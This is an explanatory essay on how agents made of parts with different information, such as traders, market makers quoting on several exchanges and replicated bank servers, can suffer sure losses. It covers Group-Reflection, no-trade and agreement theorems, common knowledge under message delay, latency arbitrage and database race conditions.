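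Voting can create the same problem. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine an expedition whose members vote on whether okapis live in a forest. Okapis are hard to spot but easy to recognise, so a sighting is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. A member's vote matters only if the other votes are evenly split. If the others vote according to what they saw, an even split means half of them saw an okapi, so a member who saw nothing should vote yes. But if everybody reasons this way, they will all vote yes even when nobody has seen one. As with the higher price for the second bet, the solution is for members who saw nothing to vote yes only some of the time.

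### When to defer to another member

Bovens and Rabinowicz also use the story to ask when members of a group should defer to one another. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle tells a person to defer to her own later probabilities. Group-Reflection extends this to the later probabilities of everyone in the group. If member i thinks it possible that somebody will give a proposition X a probability of r or less, the principle requires that:

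P_i(X | some member will give X a probability of r or less) ≤ r

In the dark, all three women are certain that somebody will soon give mixed hats a probability of 1/2. Group-Reflection therefore requires each of them to give mixed hats a probability of at most 1/2 already, but they all give it 3/4.

They are right to be. Alice has an even chance of seeing matching hats, which would lower her probability to 1/2, and an even chance of seeing different ones, which would raise it to 1. The average is 3/4, her current probability, so she satisfies the ordinary Reflection principle. If she learned in the dark that Barbara in particular was going to see matching hats, she should lower her probability to 1/2. But she knew from the start that somebody would see matching hats, so learning that should not change her probability.

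Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection can nevertheless be adapted to groups. Suppose a husband assigns a dry day a probability of 0.7, whatever his wife's probability is, and sees an even chance that hers will be 0.5 or less. The bookmaker sells him a bet for $70 that pays $100 if the day is dry, with a refund if her probability is above 0.5. He also sells him a $10 bet that pays $20 if her probability is 0.5 or less. He then offers to buy from the wife, for $50, a bet that pays $100 if the day is dry. If her probability is above 0.5, she refuses, and the couple loses the $10. If it is 0.5 or less, she accepts, and the couple loses $20 on the two weather bets and gains $10 on the bet about her probability, for a net loss of $10 again.

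The last step requires the wife to accept whenever her own probability makes the price fair. Bovens and Rabinowicz concede that this is safe to assume if only one member could be the seller, and they call the Dutch book "unassailable" in that case. In the hats story, several women may be able to sell, so each has to consider what the others will do, whereas Christensen's wife can't leave the sale to anybody else.

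Bovens and Rabinowicz propose a restricted form of Group-Reflection. A member has to defer to another only if she thinks the other shares her prior, is rational, and will later have all the evidence she has now, plus all the evidence that every other such member will have by then. Nobody in the hats story meets this last condition, because each woman can't see her own hat, so the restricted principle doesn't apply to the women and they don't violate it. It doesn't apply to Christensen's couple either if the husband thinks his wife is unduly pessimistic. In that case, Bovens and Rabinowicz blame the loss on a lack of trust between the spouses.

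Bovens and Rabinowicz argue that a Dutch book shows that something is wrong but leaves open what it is, so it doesn't prove that the violated principle is correct. Suppose somebody proposes that people should give a logical truth a probability of 0.9. A person who gives it 0.95 violates the proposal and is open to a Dutch book, but that doesn't make 0.9 right. Bovens and Rabinowicz use this example against Christensen, who rejected Dutch strategy arguments because similar arguments would support absurd demands on couples. They do conclude that a principle needs to be changed when somebody violates it and no Dutch book is possible.

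Their concession about a single seller is narrower than it may seem. They require every member of the group to know about the violation of Group-Reflection, since otherwise the bookmaker would know something that a member doesn't. A couple with different priors can meet this requirement, because the wife can know that her husband's probability is 0.7, think he is too optimistic, and still sell for $50.

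The wife missed the forecast, but if she knows that her husband's probability has risen to 0.7, and that he started from the same prior and reasons correctly, she should raise hers to 0.7 too and refuse to sell for $50. This fits the no-trade theorems reviewed in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024). These theorems typically state that people's beliefs can come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet they would all find agreeable. The bookmaker can still buy from her at $50 if she doesn't know there is news.

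## A trader with fresh news and a trader without it

Two traders at the same firm share an account. They deal in an asset that will turn out to be worth either $0 or $100, and the firm keeps some units in stock. This morning both traders thought the two values equally likely. One, the fresh trader, has since learned the correct value, while the other, the stale trader, hasn't and still values the asset at $50.

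A bookmaker who also hasn't heard the news goes to the fresh trader first. He lets her choose between selling him a unit for $10 and buying one from him for $90. She sells if she knows the asset is worthless and buys if she knows it is worth $100. The bookmaker then reverses the trade with the stale trader at $50, selling a unit if he has just bought one and buying a unit if he has just sold one. The stale trader thinks $50 is a fair price for either trade.

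| Firm's result, in dollars | Asset worth 0 | Asset worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh trader | +10 (sells for 10) | +10 (buys for 90) |
| Stale trader | −50 (buys for 50) | −50 (sells for 50) |
| Total | −40 | −40 |

The firm ends up with the same number of units and $40 less, whatever the asset is worth. Yet the traders want the same thing, had the same view this morning, and each accepted only trades that looked fair or better. The bookmaker began with no more information than the stale trader. He paid the fresh trader $10 for a trade that revealed her news, since a trader who valued the asset at $50 would have refused both to sell it for $10 and to buy it for $90. He then used the news to take $50 from her colleague.

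The fresh trader can't prevent the loss by choosing the other trade to mislead the bookmaker. If she buys for $90 when the asset is worthless, the bookmaker will buy a unit from her colleague for $50, and the firm will again lose $40. To avoid the loss, she would have to refuse both trades.

### Why a sure loss needs selection

If the trader without the news made a mistake, it was ignoring why he was getting the offer. A short proof shows that a similar mistake must occur whenever parts with a common prior suffer a sure loss.

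Suppose an agent's parts share a prior, update it correctly on what they learn, and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected dollars. Let s_i be everything part i knows when it decides, and let G_i be the whole agent's gain from that part's trade, or zero if it doesn't trade. Each part accepts only trades that are fair or better by its own information. Suppose also that there is no selection, meaning that s_i alone determines what part i is offered and whether its trade goes through. The payoff can still depend on facts the part doesn't know.

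Under these assumptions, the expected value of G_i given s_i is never negative. The law of iterated expectations says that averaging these conditional values over everything the part might know gives the overall expected value:

E[G_i] = Σ P(s_i) × E[G_i | s_i] ≥ 0

The same holds for every part, and expected values add up, so for n parts:

E[G_1 + … + G_n] = E[G_1] + … + E[G_n] ≥ 0

A sure loss would make the total negative in every state, and its average would then be negative too. So there can't be a sure loss without selection.

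The proof fails at its first step because the bookmaker selects which offer to make in each state. A part judges an offer by averaging over all the states it can't tell apart, and this average is correct if the part would receive the same offer in all of them. The stale trader averaged over a state in which the asset is worth $0 and one in which it is worth $100, but the bookmaker sells to him only when it is worth $0. If the bookmaker instead tossed a coin to decide whether to buy from the stale trader or sell to him, the firm would either gain $60 or lose $40. On average it would gain $10, all of it from the fresh trader.

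The coffee firm is a less extreme test case. Its second branch values a sack at $225. Its first branch values a sack at $275 after a frost warning, and would have valued it at about $203.57 without one. A trader who sees both prices can always buy from the cheaper branch and sell to the more expensive one, so the firm loses $50 if there is a warning and $21.43 if there isn't. If he must instead commit in advance to buying from the second branch and selling to the first, the firm loses $50 with probability 0.3 and gains $21.43 with probability 0.7, which averages to zero.

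Selection can also happen without anybody watching the parts. In the Sleeping Beauty experiment, tails brought more offers than heads, and a Beauty who gave heads a probability of 1/2 lost money as a result. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* gives an example of the opposite arrangement, in which Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3 whenever she wakes, but her waking bet counts only once even if she wakes twice. Suppose that on Sunday she makes an even $15 bet on heads, and on waking she risks $20 to win $10 on tails. Both bets are fair by her probabilities, but together they lose her $5 however the coin lands. If only the Monday bet counts, she should use the probability of tails given that today is Monday. That probability is 1/2, so she would refuse the second bet.

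The common prior is essential to the proof. In *Collective Arbitrage and the Value of Cooperation*, Biagini, Doldi and colleagues (2024) give an example of two agents who invest in separate markets. The first agent's position loses $5 if some event happens and gains $5 if it doesn't. The second's gains $10 if the event happens and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each position costs nothing at its own market's prices, which imply a probability of 1/2 for the event in the first market and 1/6 in the second. Together, the positions gain $5 if the event happens and $3 if it doesn't. An agent whose two parts took the opposite sides at those probabilities would be certain to lose those amounts, even if it agreed to both trades before anyone learned anything.

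### Policies that include refusal

The parts can also avoid a sure loss when there is selection, provided that each may decline any offer and that the agent gains and loses nothing if they all decline. Declining everything is then one of the joint policies available to them, and its expected total for the agent is zero. The joint policy with the highest expected total must therefore be worth at least zero. A policy that brings a sure loss has a negative expected total, so it cannot be the best one.

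This result holds whatever the bookmaker knows and however he chooses his offers, as long as the ranking takes his behaviour into account. The parts don't need to communicate once their news arrives, but they do need a common policy. Team decision theory is the study of how to find the best policy for parts that share a goal but have different information.

The firm does best when the fresh trader accepts and her colleague refuses, which makes it $10 in both states. If both accept, the firm loses $40. If the fresh trader refuses, the bookmaker has nothing to copy, and the firm breaks even.

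The stale trader can reach this policy by treating the offer as evidence. If he knows the bookmaker's method, he can work out what it means when the bookmaker wants to sell:

P(worth 0 | bookmaker sells) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

A unit on sale for $50 is worth nothing, so he refuses it. Likewise, a unit that the bookmaker wants to buy for $50 is worth $100. More generally, a part can include in what it knows both the offer and the fact that its trade will go through. Alice did this when she asked how likely mixed hats were given that the bookmaker picked her. If the trade is still fair on that information, the proof of the first result applies again.

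The repair depends on how well the stale trader understands the bookmaker. Suppose the stale trader gives probability q to the bookmaker copying the fresh trader's news, and otherwise thinks the bookmaker chooses at random whether to buy or sell. When the bookmaker offers him a unit, the stale trader values it at 50 − 50q dollars. At a price of $50, he refuses if q is above zero. But the bookmaker can lower the price. If q is 10%, the stale trader values the unit at $45 and will pay $40. The bookmaker bought it from the fresh trader for $10, so the firm loses $30. If the asset is worth $100, the bookmaker can sell a unit to the fresh trader for $90 and buy one from the stale trader for $60, and the firm again loses $30.

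This works whenever q is below 80%, because the stale trader will then pay more than $10. If the bookmaker had offered the fresh trader only $1 of profit, with prices of $1 and $99, the limit would be 98%, assuming a generous price doesn't make the stale trader more suspicious. If the bookmaker really is copying the news every time, even nearly complete suspicion may not protect the stale trader.

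The second result still holds here, but it does little to protect the firm. It rules out only a loss in every state that the agent considers possible. The stale trader considers it possible that the bookmaker chooses at random, in which case the firm might gain. The loss is certain only given how the bookmaker actually behaves, and the prior is a poor model of that behavior.

Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, study bettors with a similar blind spot. Each bettor pays the same fee to guess the next result of a process that they all treat as tosses of a possibly biased coin, and those who guess correctly share the pot. Most have seen only a public record of past results and don't realise that one rival has a longer record. She can exploit them because she can work out how they will bet without their being able to do the same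 to her. But if she sells some of her data to another bettor, competition between the two can leave the uninformed bettors with a profit and her with a loss.

Refusing every offer can also cost the stale trader money. Suppose that 2% of his offers come from the bookmaker and 98% from ordinary customers, who will sell for $45 or buy for $55 because they want to deal quickly. Whether a customer buys or sells has nothing to do with the news. The bookmaker uses the same prices, so the stale trader can't tell him from a customer. The stale trader gains $5 on average from a trade with a customer and loses $45 on a trade with the bookmaker. If he accepts every offer, he makes an average of 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 45 = $4 per offer. He should accept as long as the bookmaker makes fewer than 10% of the offers.

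The firm would do better still if the fresh trader refused the bookmaker's first offer, since he would then have no news to copy and no reason to visit the stale trader. The firm would keep the 0.98 × $5 = $4.90 per offer that it earns from customers, compared with $4.20 if she deals with him. But she may not know where he is going next. If she accepts, she gains $10 from him and the stale trader loses $45, so the firm loses $35 on each of his visits. This isn't a sure loss, because the firm didn't know in advance that the bookmaker would call. It is more like a shop's losses from theft, which the owner could end by closing the shop.

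Sometimes a part can't refuse a trade. If the stale trader has promised to deal at $50, only the fresh trader can protect the firm, by turning down a guaranteed $10. She will understand why she should do this only if she knows about the promise and expects the bookmaker to visit her colleague next. If neither trader can refuse, the firm loses $40 under every policy.

### The published theorems

Hellman and Pintér prove the first result and its converse. They consider a finite number of possible states and give each player a schedule with a payoff for every state. Whatever a player has learned, she must expect not to lose on her schedule. An outsider with no news has a probability distribution over the states. Either this distribution is a common prior for the players, or there are schedules of this kind whose total the outsider expects to be negative, but not both. If such schedules exist,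 they call the distribution a multiplayer money pump.

The two traders have a common prior and still lose $40, but they aren't a counterexample to the theorem, because the players in the theorem judge their whole schedules. The stale trader's schedule loses $50 whether the asset is worth $0 or $100, and he would reject it if he saw it written out. He accepts because he sees one offer at a time and doesn't know, or doesn't consider, what he would have been offered in the other state.

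Hellman and Pintér also show that players can start from different priors and end up with the beliefs they would have had if they had shared one. Their example has five states. The first player will learn whether the true state is among the first three or the last two, and the second will learn whether it is among the first two or the last three. The second player thinks all five are equally likely, while the first gives each of the first three a probability of 1/6 and each of the last two 1/4. After her news, the first player gives each remaining state 1/3 or 1/2, depending on whether three or two remain, as she would have if she had also started with equal probabilities. A bookmaker could exploit the players' different priors before the news arrives, when the first player gives the first three states a total probability of 1/2 and the second gives them 3/5, but not afterwards.

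A common prior can also be too weak to protect the players. In another of their examples, two players agree completely about the first two of four states. If one of the other two occurs, both players know it is the third or the fourth, but one thinks these equally likely while the other is certain it is the third. A distribution that gives the last two states zero probability still counts as a common prior. If one of those states occurs, the players will be willing to bet against each other, and a bookmaker can take a cut from both. A common prior reliably protects an agent's parts only if it gives positive probability to everything they might learn.

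In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) describe a mediator whose trades satisfy the no-selection condition exactly. He deals in a good that is worth either $1 or nothing. Each person will buy or sell it at a price equal to her own probability that it is worth $1, and the mediator decides how much to trade with her based only on that probability. Nobody expects to gain or lose at that price, so if the people have a common prior, the mediator makes nothing on average. Arieli and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no such scheme can earn him an average profit, the people's probabilities could have come from a common prior.

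This can reveal conflicts that are otherwise hard to see. Suppose three people's probabilities are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mediator sells a unit to anyone whose probability is above 2/3 and buys one from anyone whose probability is below 1/3. On average, his sales bring in 2/3 of a dollar more than his purchases cost, and the extra units he has to supply are worth at most 5/9 of a dollar. He therefore makes at least 11 cents on average, so the three can't all have updated correctly from a common prior, although any two of them could have. The mediator would make nothing on average from the fresh and stale traders if he based each trade only on that trader's own behaviour. To make money from them, he has to let one trader's behaviour guide his trade with the other.

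Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle proved a related theorem about games in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990). A player who chooses one action over another shows that she would accept certain bets about what the other players will do, on condition that she takes that action. An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if an outside observer can't combine such bets from all the players into a set that never loses him money and makes him some if that outcome occurs. Nau and McCardle assume that payoffs are in money, that the players are risk-neutral, and that everyone knows the payoffs. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has some chance of occurring in a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a device gives each player a private recommendation, drawn from a distribution that they all know, and no player can do better by ignoring hers. The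 distribution serves as a common prior. Each bet depends only on the player's own action, so this theorem also excludes selection.

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem is about beliefs and doesn't involve bets. If two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The proof uses the same averaging as the first result. If the probabilities x and y are common knowledge, there is a set of states C that both people recognise whenever it occurs, and throughout C the first person's probability is x and the second's is y. The first person's probability averages to x over C, so the prior probability of the event given C must be x. By the same argument it must be y, so x and y are equal.

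The two traders can even have common knowledge that they disagree. Both may know that the stale trader gives the higher value a probability of 1/2 and that the fresh trader gives it either 0 or 1. The theorem allows this because the fresh trader's actual probability isn't common knowledge, and if the stale trader learned it, he would adopt it.

Without common knowledge, disagreements can be large and frequent. Arieli and colleagues describe two people with a common prior who each arrive at a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. A person at 2/3 can correctly believe that the other is twice as likely to be at 1/3 as at 2/3. Arieli and colleagues also prove a version of Aumann's theorem that limits the disagreement according to how far the people are from common knowledge. The two traders are at this limit because one knows everything relevant and the other knows nothing.

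Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem of 1982 applies Aumann's idea to markets. It assumes that people have already made every worthwhile trade before the news, don't enjoy risk, and agree about what any piece of news would mean. If private news then leads to a proposed trade, and it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone accepts it, nobody can expect to gain from it. In the traders' case, the bookmaker gains $40, the fresh trader gains $10 and the stale trader loses $50. If the whole scheme were common knowledge, the stale trader could see that the others' gains had to come from him and would refuse.

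### News that takes time to arrive

Aumann's theorem and the no-trade theorem both require common knowledge, and uncertainty about how long a message takes to arrive can prevent it. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show this with two computer processors, but the same example works with the two traders. At noon, the trader with fresh news sends her colleague a message that doesn't include the time. Both traders know that it will arrive either immediately or after exactly one second.

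The stale trader knows the news as soon as the message arrives. The fresh trader can't be sure that he knows it until one second after noon. He understands that she has to wait a second, but he doesn't know when she sent the message. It may have arrived immediately, so he can't be sure that she is sure until one second after he received it. But the message may have taken a second to reach him, so she can't be sure that he is sure that she is sure until two seconds after noon. Every further round takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the traders never reach it.

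Their uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. If both knew that the message would take exactly one second, they would have common knowledge of it one second after noon. The same would be true if she wrote the time on the message and they had a shared clock. Halpern and Moses prove that common knowledge has to begin at the same moment for everybody, which is impossible if nobody can be sure when the others have heard. If messages can get lost or take arbitrarily long, sending them can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without them.

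The result is less damaging for the traders than it sounds. The trader without the news will stop valuing the asset at $50 once he gets the message, even if he doesn't know whether his colleague knows he has it. Before then, he can still refuse the bookmaker's offer if he understands how the bookmaker chooses it. Neither of the two general results requires common knowledge of the news.

The traders do need common knowledge if they have to act at exactly the same moment. Suppose they both publish a price of $50 and want to change it to $100 together, so that the bookmaker never finds them quoting different prices. Halpern and Moses show that actions guaranteed to be simultaneous require common knowledge that they are taking place. The trader with fresh news can't achieve this by telling her colleague to change his price when he gets the message, but she can tell him at noon to change it at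 five past, if they have a shared clock and the message is sure to arrive by then. She then has to keep publishing the old price for five minutes after she knows it is wrong.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict about time, because uncertain delays of a few milliseconds would prevent people in an online meeting from ever having common knowledge of what they said, however many messages they exchanged. Their definition ties each person's knowledge to an event that person can recognise, such as sending or receiving a message. The fresh trader knows, when she sends the news, that the stale trader will know it when he receives it. When he receives it, he knows that she knew this when she sent it, and so on. This kind of common knowledge is possible even if a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight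 hours to deliver the message, as long as the pigeon always arrives.

Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of Aumann's theorem for their definition, and say that the no-trade theorem can be extended in the same way to people who confirm a trade at different times. But the trader without the news still has old information until the message arrives. If the bookmaker reaches him while the pigeon is in the air, the firm can still lose $40.

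Their agreement theorem also covers only facts that don't change over time. Suppose a woman sends a message on Monday, when it is raining, and her friend receives it on Tuesday, when the sun is out. She is certain when she sends it that it is raining today, and he is certain when he reads it that it isn't. They can have common knowledge of both probabilities, in the new sense, without either being wrong. They would have to agree about whether it rained on Monday, and so would traders about what an asset was worth at noon on Monday. But traders usually need its current price, and they can't learn from a message how the price has changed since it was sent.

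## One market maker quoting prices on several exchanges

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same security throughout the day. Traders call its offer to buy a bid, its offer to sell an ask, and the difference between the two prices the spread. Suppose a firm values a share at $100.00 and quotes it on two exchanges. On each, it bids $99.99 for up to 100 shares and asks $100.01 for up to 100. Anyone can trade at these prices on an exchange until the firm's message changing them reaches that exchange.

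The two quotes are very simple parts of a composite agent. They trade for one account, and each is set by the last instruction sent to it. Like the stale trader who had promised to deal at $50, each must trade when an order meets its price.

News now raises the firm's estimate of the share's value to $100.10, so it wants to bid $100.09 and ask $100.11. Its computer is next to Exchange A, and a fibre-optic cable connects it to Exchange B, 50 kilometres away. A faster trader has computers at both exchanges, connected by radio. Its signals arrive sooner than the firm's because radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. The times below are illustrative and in microseconds (millionths of a second).

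| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The firm gets the news and sends new prices to both exchanges |
| 60 | Exchange A publishes the firm's new bid of $100.09 |
| 80 | The trader's computer reads it and sends an order to each exchange |
| 90 | The trader sells the firm 100 shares on A at $100.09 |
| 260 | The trader buys 100 shares from the firm on B at $100.01 |
| 300 | The firm's new prices reach B, too late |

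The firm has the same number of shares as before, but $8 less cash. Traders call this "sniping a stale quote." Economists use the term "latency arbitrage" for profits that depend mainly on reacting first.

### Where the faster trader gets the news

The trader could also have profited without looking at Exchange A. Suppose she gets the news herself, and her order reaches B before the firm's message. She buys 100 shares at $100.01 that now seem to be worth $100.10, for an expected gain of $9. The same thing could happen to a firm with one quote on one exchange, which has no second price to conflict with the first, so this trade doesn't test the firm's coherence. She also risks losing $6 if the share falls back to $99.95.

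The trader doesn't need to get the news before the firm does. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which handle orders one at a time, so somebody comes first even if the whole market sees the news at the same instant. The firm can know everything the trader knows and still lose because its message is second in the queue.

The trader in the table used only the firm's own prices. She bought at the ask of $100.01 and sold at the bid of $100.09, so once both orders had succeeded, her $8 profit didn't depend on what the share turned out to be worth. The firm lost money the same way the coffee firm did, with two quotes in place of two branches. Her trade requires a larger price change than trading on the news does, because the new bid has to be above the old ask. If the news had raised the share's value only to $100.02, the new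 bid would have equalled the old ask at $100.01. She could not have locked in a profit, although someone trading on the news could still have expected to make a cent per share.

The second case is closer to a money pump, but it doesn't quite fit the definition, which requires each trade to be acceptable when offered. The firm was willing to sell at $100.01 when it posted the quote, but by the time the trader bought on B, it no longer was and had already sent a message to withdraw the quote. The firm had accepted the risk of leaving a quote on B that it couldn't withdraw instantly.

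The loss also depends on the exchange's rules. Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The firm's message would then arrive in time unless an auction fell in the 40 microseconds between the trader's order and the message. The firm would almost always keep its $8, even with the same beliefs, preferences and cable.

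Even under the present rules, the firm could wait 240 microseconds before sending the new prices to A. Both quotes would then change at the same moment, so traders couldn't use the change on A to trade against the old quote on the other exchange. But anyone who had the news from elsewhere would have longer to trade against the old quote on A. The firm has to decide which of these two groups is the greater danger.

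### What researchers have measured

Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between an S&P 500 futures contract and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices normally move together, but over a millisecond the correlation breaks down. A trader who sees the futures price rise can sell the futures and buy the fund before the fund's price follows. Competition made traders faster at this. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed the same.

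Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, cite the earlier paper's estimate that arbitrage in this pair alone was worth about $75 million a year. They wanted to measure latency arbitrage across a whole market, which is difficult with ordinary exchange data because they omit failed attempts to take or cancel a quote. They obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include these attempts, for the FTSE 350 index of large British companies. The records cover 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

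They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade against the same quotes or cancel them at nearly the same time, and at least one attempt succeeded and one failed. At least one participant had to be trying to trade, and the second message had to come too soon to be a reaction to the first.

| Races on the London Stock Exchange, 2015 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
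| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds; median 46 |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average profit per race | About £2 |
| FTSE 100 races won by cancelling a quote | About 10% |

Chance can't explain these numbers. If messages arrived at random, two that could form a race would land within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day in the average FTSE 100 share. But whoever posted the quotes doesn't face a sure loss. In about a fifth of races, the winner had a loss, measured at the price one second later.

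Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Other ways of counting races gave global totals between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The global figure is less reliable because it assumes that other markets resemble London's.

The study can't show how often a trader learned the news from the same firm's quote on another exchange because, as *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) points out, it covered races at a single venue. That paper also reports that traders in the United States who bought data directly from the exchanges saw new quotes within tens of microseconds, while those relying on the official combined feed waited about 1,128 microseconds in a sample from 2015 and 2016. It cites a separate study of dark pools, private venues where trades can take place at prices copied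 from public exchanges. When the copied price was stale, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side between 96% and 99% of the time, compared with about half if they had chosen sides at random.

More recent evidence about races is less conclusive. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines transactions a few microseconds apart at CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Races are the leading explanation for the close timing, but CME's public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

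*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) estimates what stale quotes cost in cryptocurrency trading. It studies four pools that exchange ether for a dollar-backed coin. A pool is a program that sets its price by a formula, and its quote can stay out of date for about 12 seconds because the blockchain settles trades in blocks. The paper compares the pools' prices from June to August 2026 with those on Binance, a faster exchange. When the market was trending, people who traded in its direction paid an effective spread 11.1 basis points lower than people who traded against it, a difference of about $11 on a $10,000 trade. The pattern was the same in all four pools, as one would expect if traders were exploiting old prices.

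### How much one update can cost

The trader in the example could make $8 and no more, because the firm had offered only 100 shares at the old price. More generally, suppose the firm offers q shares on the slower exchange, and n pieces of news change the share's value by g_1 to g_n. The firm's total loss from conflicts between its two quotes is limited:

Loss ≤ q × (|g_1| + … + |g_n|)

The spread makes the actual loss smaller. In the example, the value rose by 10 cents a share and the firm lost 8. Once B has the new prices, the trader has to wait for more news, whereas she could exploit cyclic preferences for as long as trade continued. The limit would fail if the firm's software offered another 100 shares at the old price whenever someone bought the first 100. The trader could then keep buying until the firm's message arrived, which might take a long time if a cable broke.

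To estimate the size of a typical gap, we can treat the price as a random walk. In this model, price changes over separate periods are independent and average to zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the change over one second, the change over t seconds follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ√t. Ignoring its sign, the average size of a draw from a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The average gap after a delay of t seconds is therefore:

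E|gap| = σ√t × √(2/π) = σ√(2t/π)

For a share with a σ of 1 cent, the average gap is 0.8 cents after a second and 0.014 cents after the 300 microseconds in the example. The example's gap was much larger, at 10 cents, because news had just arrived, which usually isn't the case.

Real prices move less smoothly than a random walk. In the data that Adadurov and colleagues used, the price didn't change in 73% of seconds. On a random walk, cutting the delay from 12 seconds to one would reduce the average gap by 71%, but in their data the gap fell by 84.5%. Sudden jumps may also help explain why the opportunities between the S&P futures and the fund stayed equally profitable as they became shorter. If news moves a price all at once, a fast trader can find the whole gap a few milliseconds later.

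More frequent updates don't necessarily reduce the total loss. If the firm updates its price four times a second instead of once, the average gap halves, but the trader gets four times as many chances. The table uses Adadurov and colleagues' formula for a random walk, again with σ = 1 cent. It assumes that the trader buys or sells one share just before each update whenever that is profitable.

| Firm's average loss, in cents per second | One update a second | Four updates a second |
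| --- | --- | --- |
| No spread | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Bid and ask each 1 cent from the last known value | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Updating more often doubles the loss when there is no spread, because even the smallest gap is worth exploiting. With a spread, it cuts the loss by about four-fifths, because few gaps grow beyond 1 cent in a quarter of a second.

### How the spread pays for delay

The spread also brings in money from ordinary customers. Adadurov and colleagues calculate how wide it has to be for a market maker to break even. Let s be half the spread, and let θ be the fraction of potential orders that come from fast traders. A(s) is the average amount by which the gap exceeds s, counting zero whenever it doesn't. The firm breaks even when:

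(1 − θ) × s = θ × A(s)

Suppose quotes are a second old when orders arrive, σ is 1 cent, and one potential order in five comes from a fast trader. The firm breaks even with a half-spread of about 0.16 cents, because four customers pay it a total of 0.65 cents, which covers its average loss to the fast trader. If the price follows a random walk, the required spread grows with the square root of the delay, so quotes a quarter of a second old would need half the spread.

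A firm can therefore lose money on every trade with fast traders and still have a sensible policy, like the stale trader who accepted every offer. Its ordinary customers pay for the delay. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm has to invest in speed to protect its quotes, and investors pay a wider spread. In London, Aquilina and colleagues put the cost of races at 0.53 basis points of the trading outside them, or about 50p on a £10,000 trade. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points, and they estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

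Quoting on more exchanges can make the required spread much wider. Suppose the firm in the break-even example goes from quoting on one exchange to quoting on five, but still gets only four customer orders. Fast traders can now hit five stale quotes instead of one, and the same formula gives a half-spread of about 0.50 cents, three times as much as before. If the firm had been offering 100 shares on one exchange, it could avoid exposing more shares by offering 20 on each of the five. But a customer who wanted 100 shares would then have to buy from all five quotes, and a fast trader who noticed the first purchases could reach the remaining quotes before the customer does.

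## Two servers paying out the same balance

The market maker lost money because its two quotes priced the same share differently. A bank can lose money even when the records on its two servers agree exactly. Suppose it keeps a customer's balance of $100 on a server in London and a copy on a server in Sydney. The customer withdraws $100 in London at the same moment her husband withdraws $100 in Sydney. Each server reads a balance of $100, approves the payment and subtracts $100. When the servers exchange records and combine the two subtractions, the account stands at −$100.

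Each server followed the rule "never pay out more than the balance", using the balance it had read. Both figures were current at that moment. Each payment then made the other server's figure wrong before a message about the payment could reach that server.

The rule leaves out the probability, p, that the other server is paying out the same $100. Suppose the bank earns 50 cents from each withdrawal. If the other server is also paying, this payment costs the bank $100, assuming the money never comes back. Approving the request is then worth 0.50 − 100p dollars, which is positive only if p is below 0.5%. That is probably true for most customers, but p is 1 for somebody who sends both requests on purpose. This is selection again, because the second server gets its request only when the first server gets one too. Inconsistent beliefs don't explain the bank's loss, since nobody asked either server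 to bet or to state a probability.

The bank's records may not show the loss. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) describes databases that keep only the latest version of a balance when two versions conflict. In such a database, each server would record a new balance of $0, and the account would show $0 after paying out $200.

### One database with many parts

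The same thing can happen with a single copy of the balance. A website usually runs its program many times at once, and every run uses the same database. If each run reads the balance and then writes a new one, two runs can both read it before either writes. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) gives an example in which two requests for $99 arrive when the balance is $100, and the program pays out $198. Two requests rarely come that close together on a quiet website, but anyone who can automate requests can send many at once.

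If two servers each handle requests one at a time, the bank can overpay by at most $100, because each server refuses further withdrawals after recording its own withdrawal. If n runs all read a balance of $100 before any of them writes, the bank can overpay by (n − 1) × $100. Each run is a separate part of the agent, so whoever sends the requests determines how many parts there are.

Flexcoin, a Canadian bitcoin exchange, closed in March 2014 after a theft of this kind. The attacker took 896 bitcoins, worth $574,000 according to ITPro's *Hackers close Flexcoin Bitcoin exchange after stealing $600K*. Flexcoin said that the attacker had sent thousands of simultaneous requests to move coins from one Flexcoin account to another, overdrawing the first account before its balance changed. The second account then showed a balance that no deposit had paid for. The attacker repeated this through more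 accounts and then withdrew real coins.

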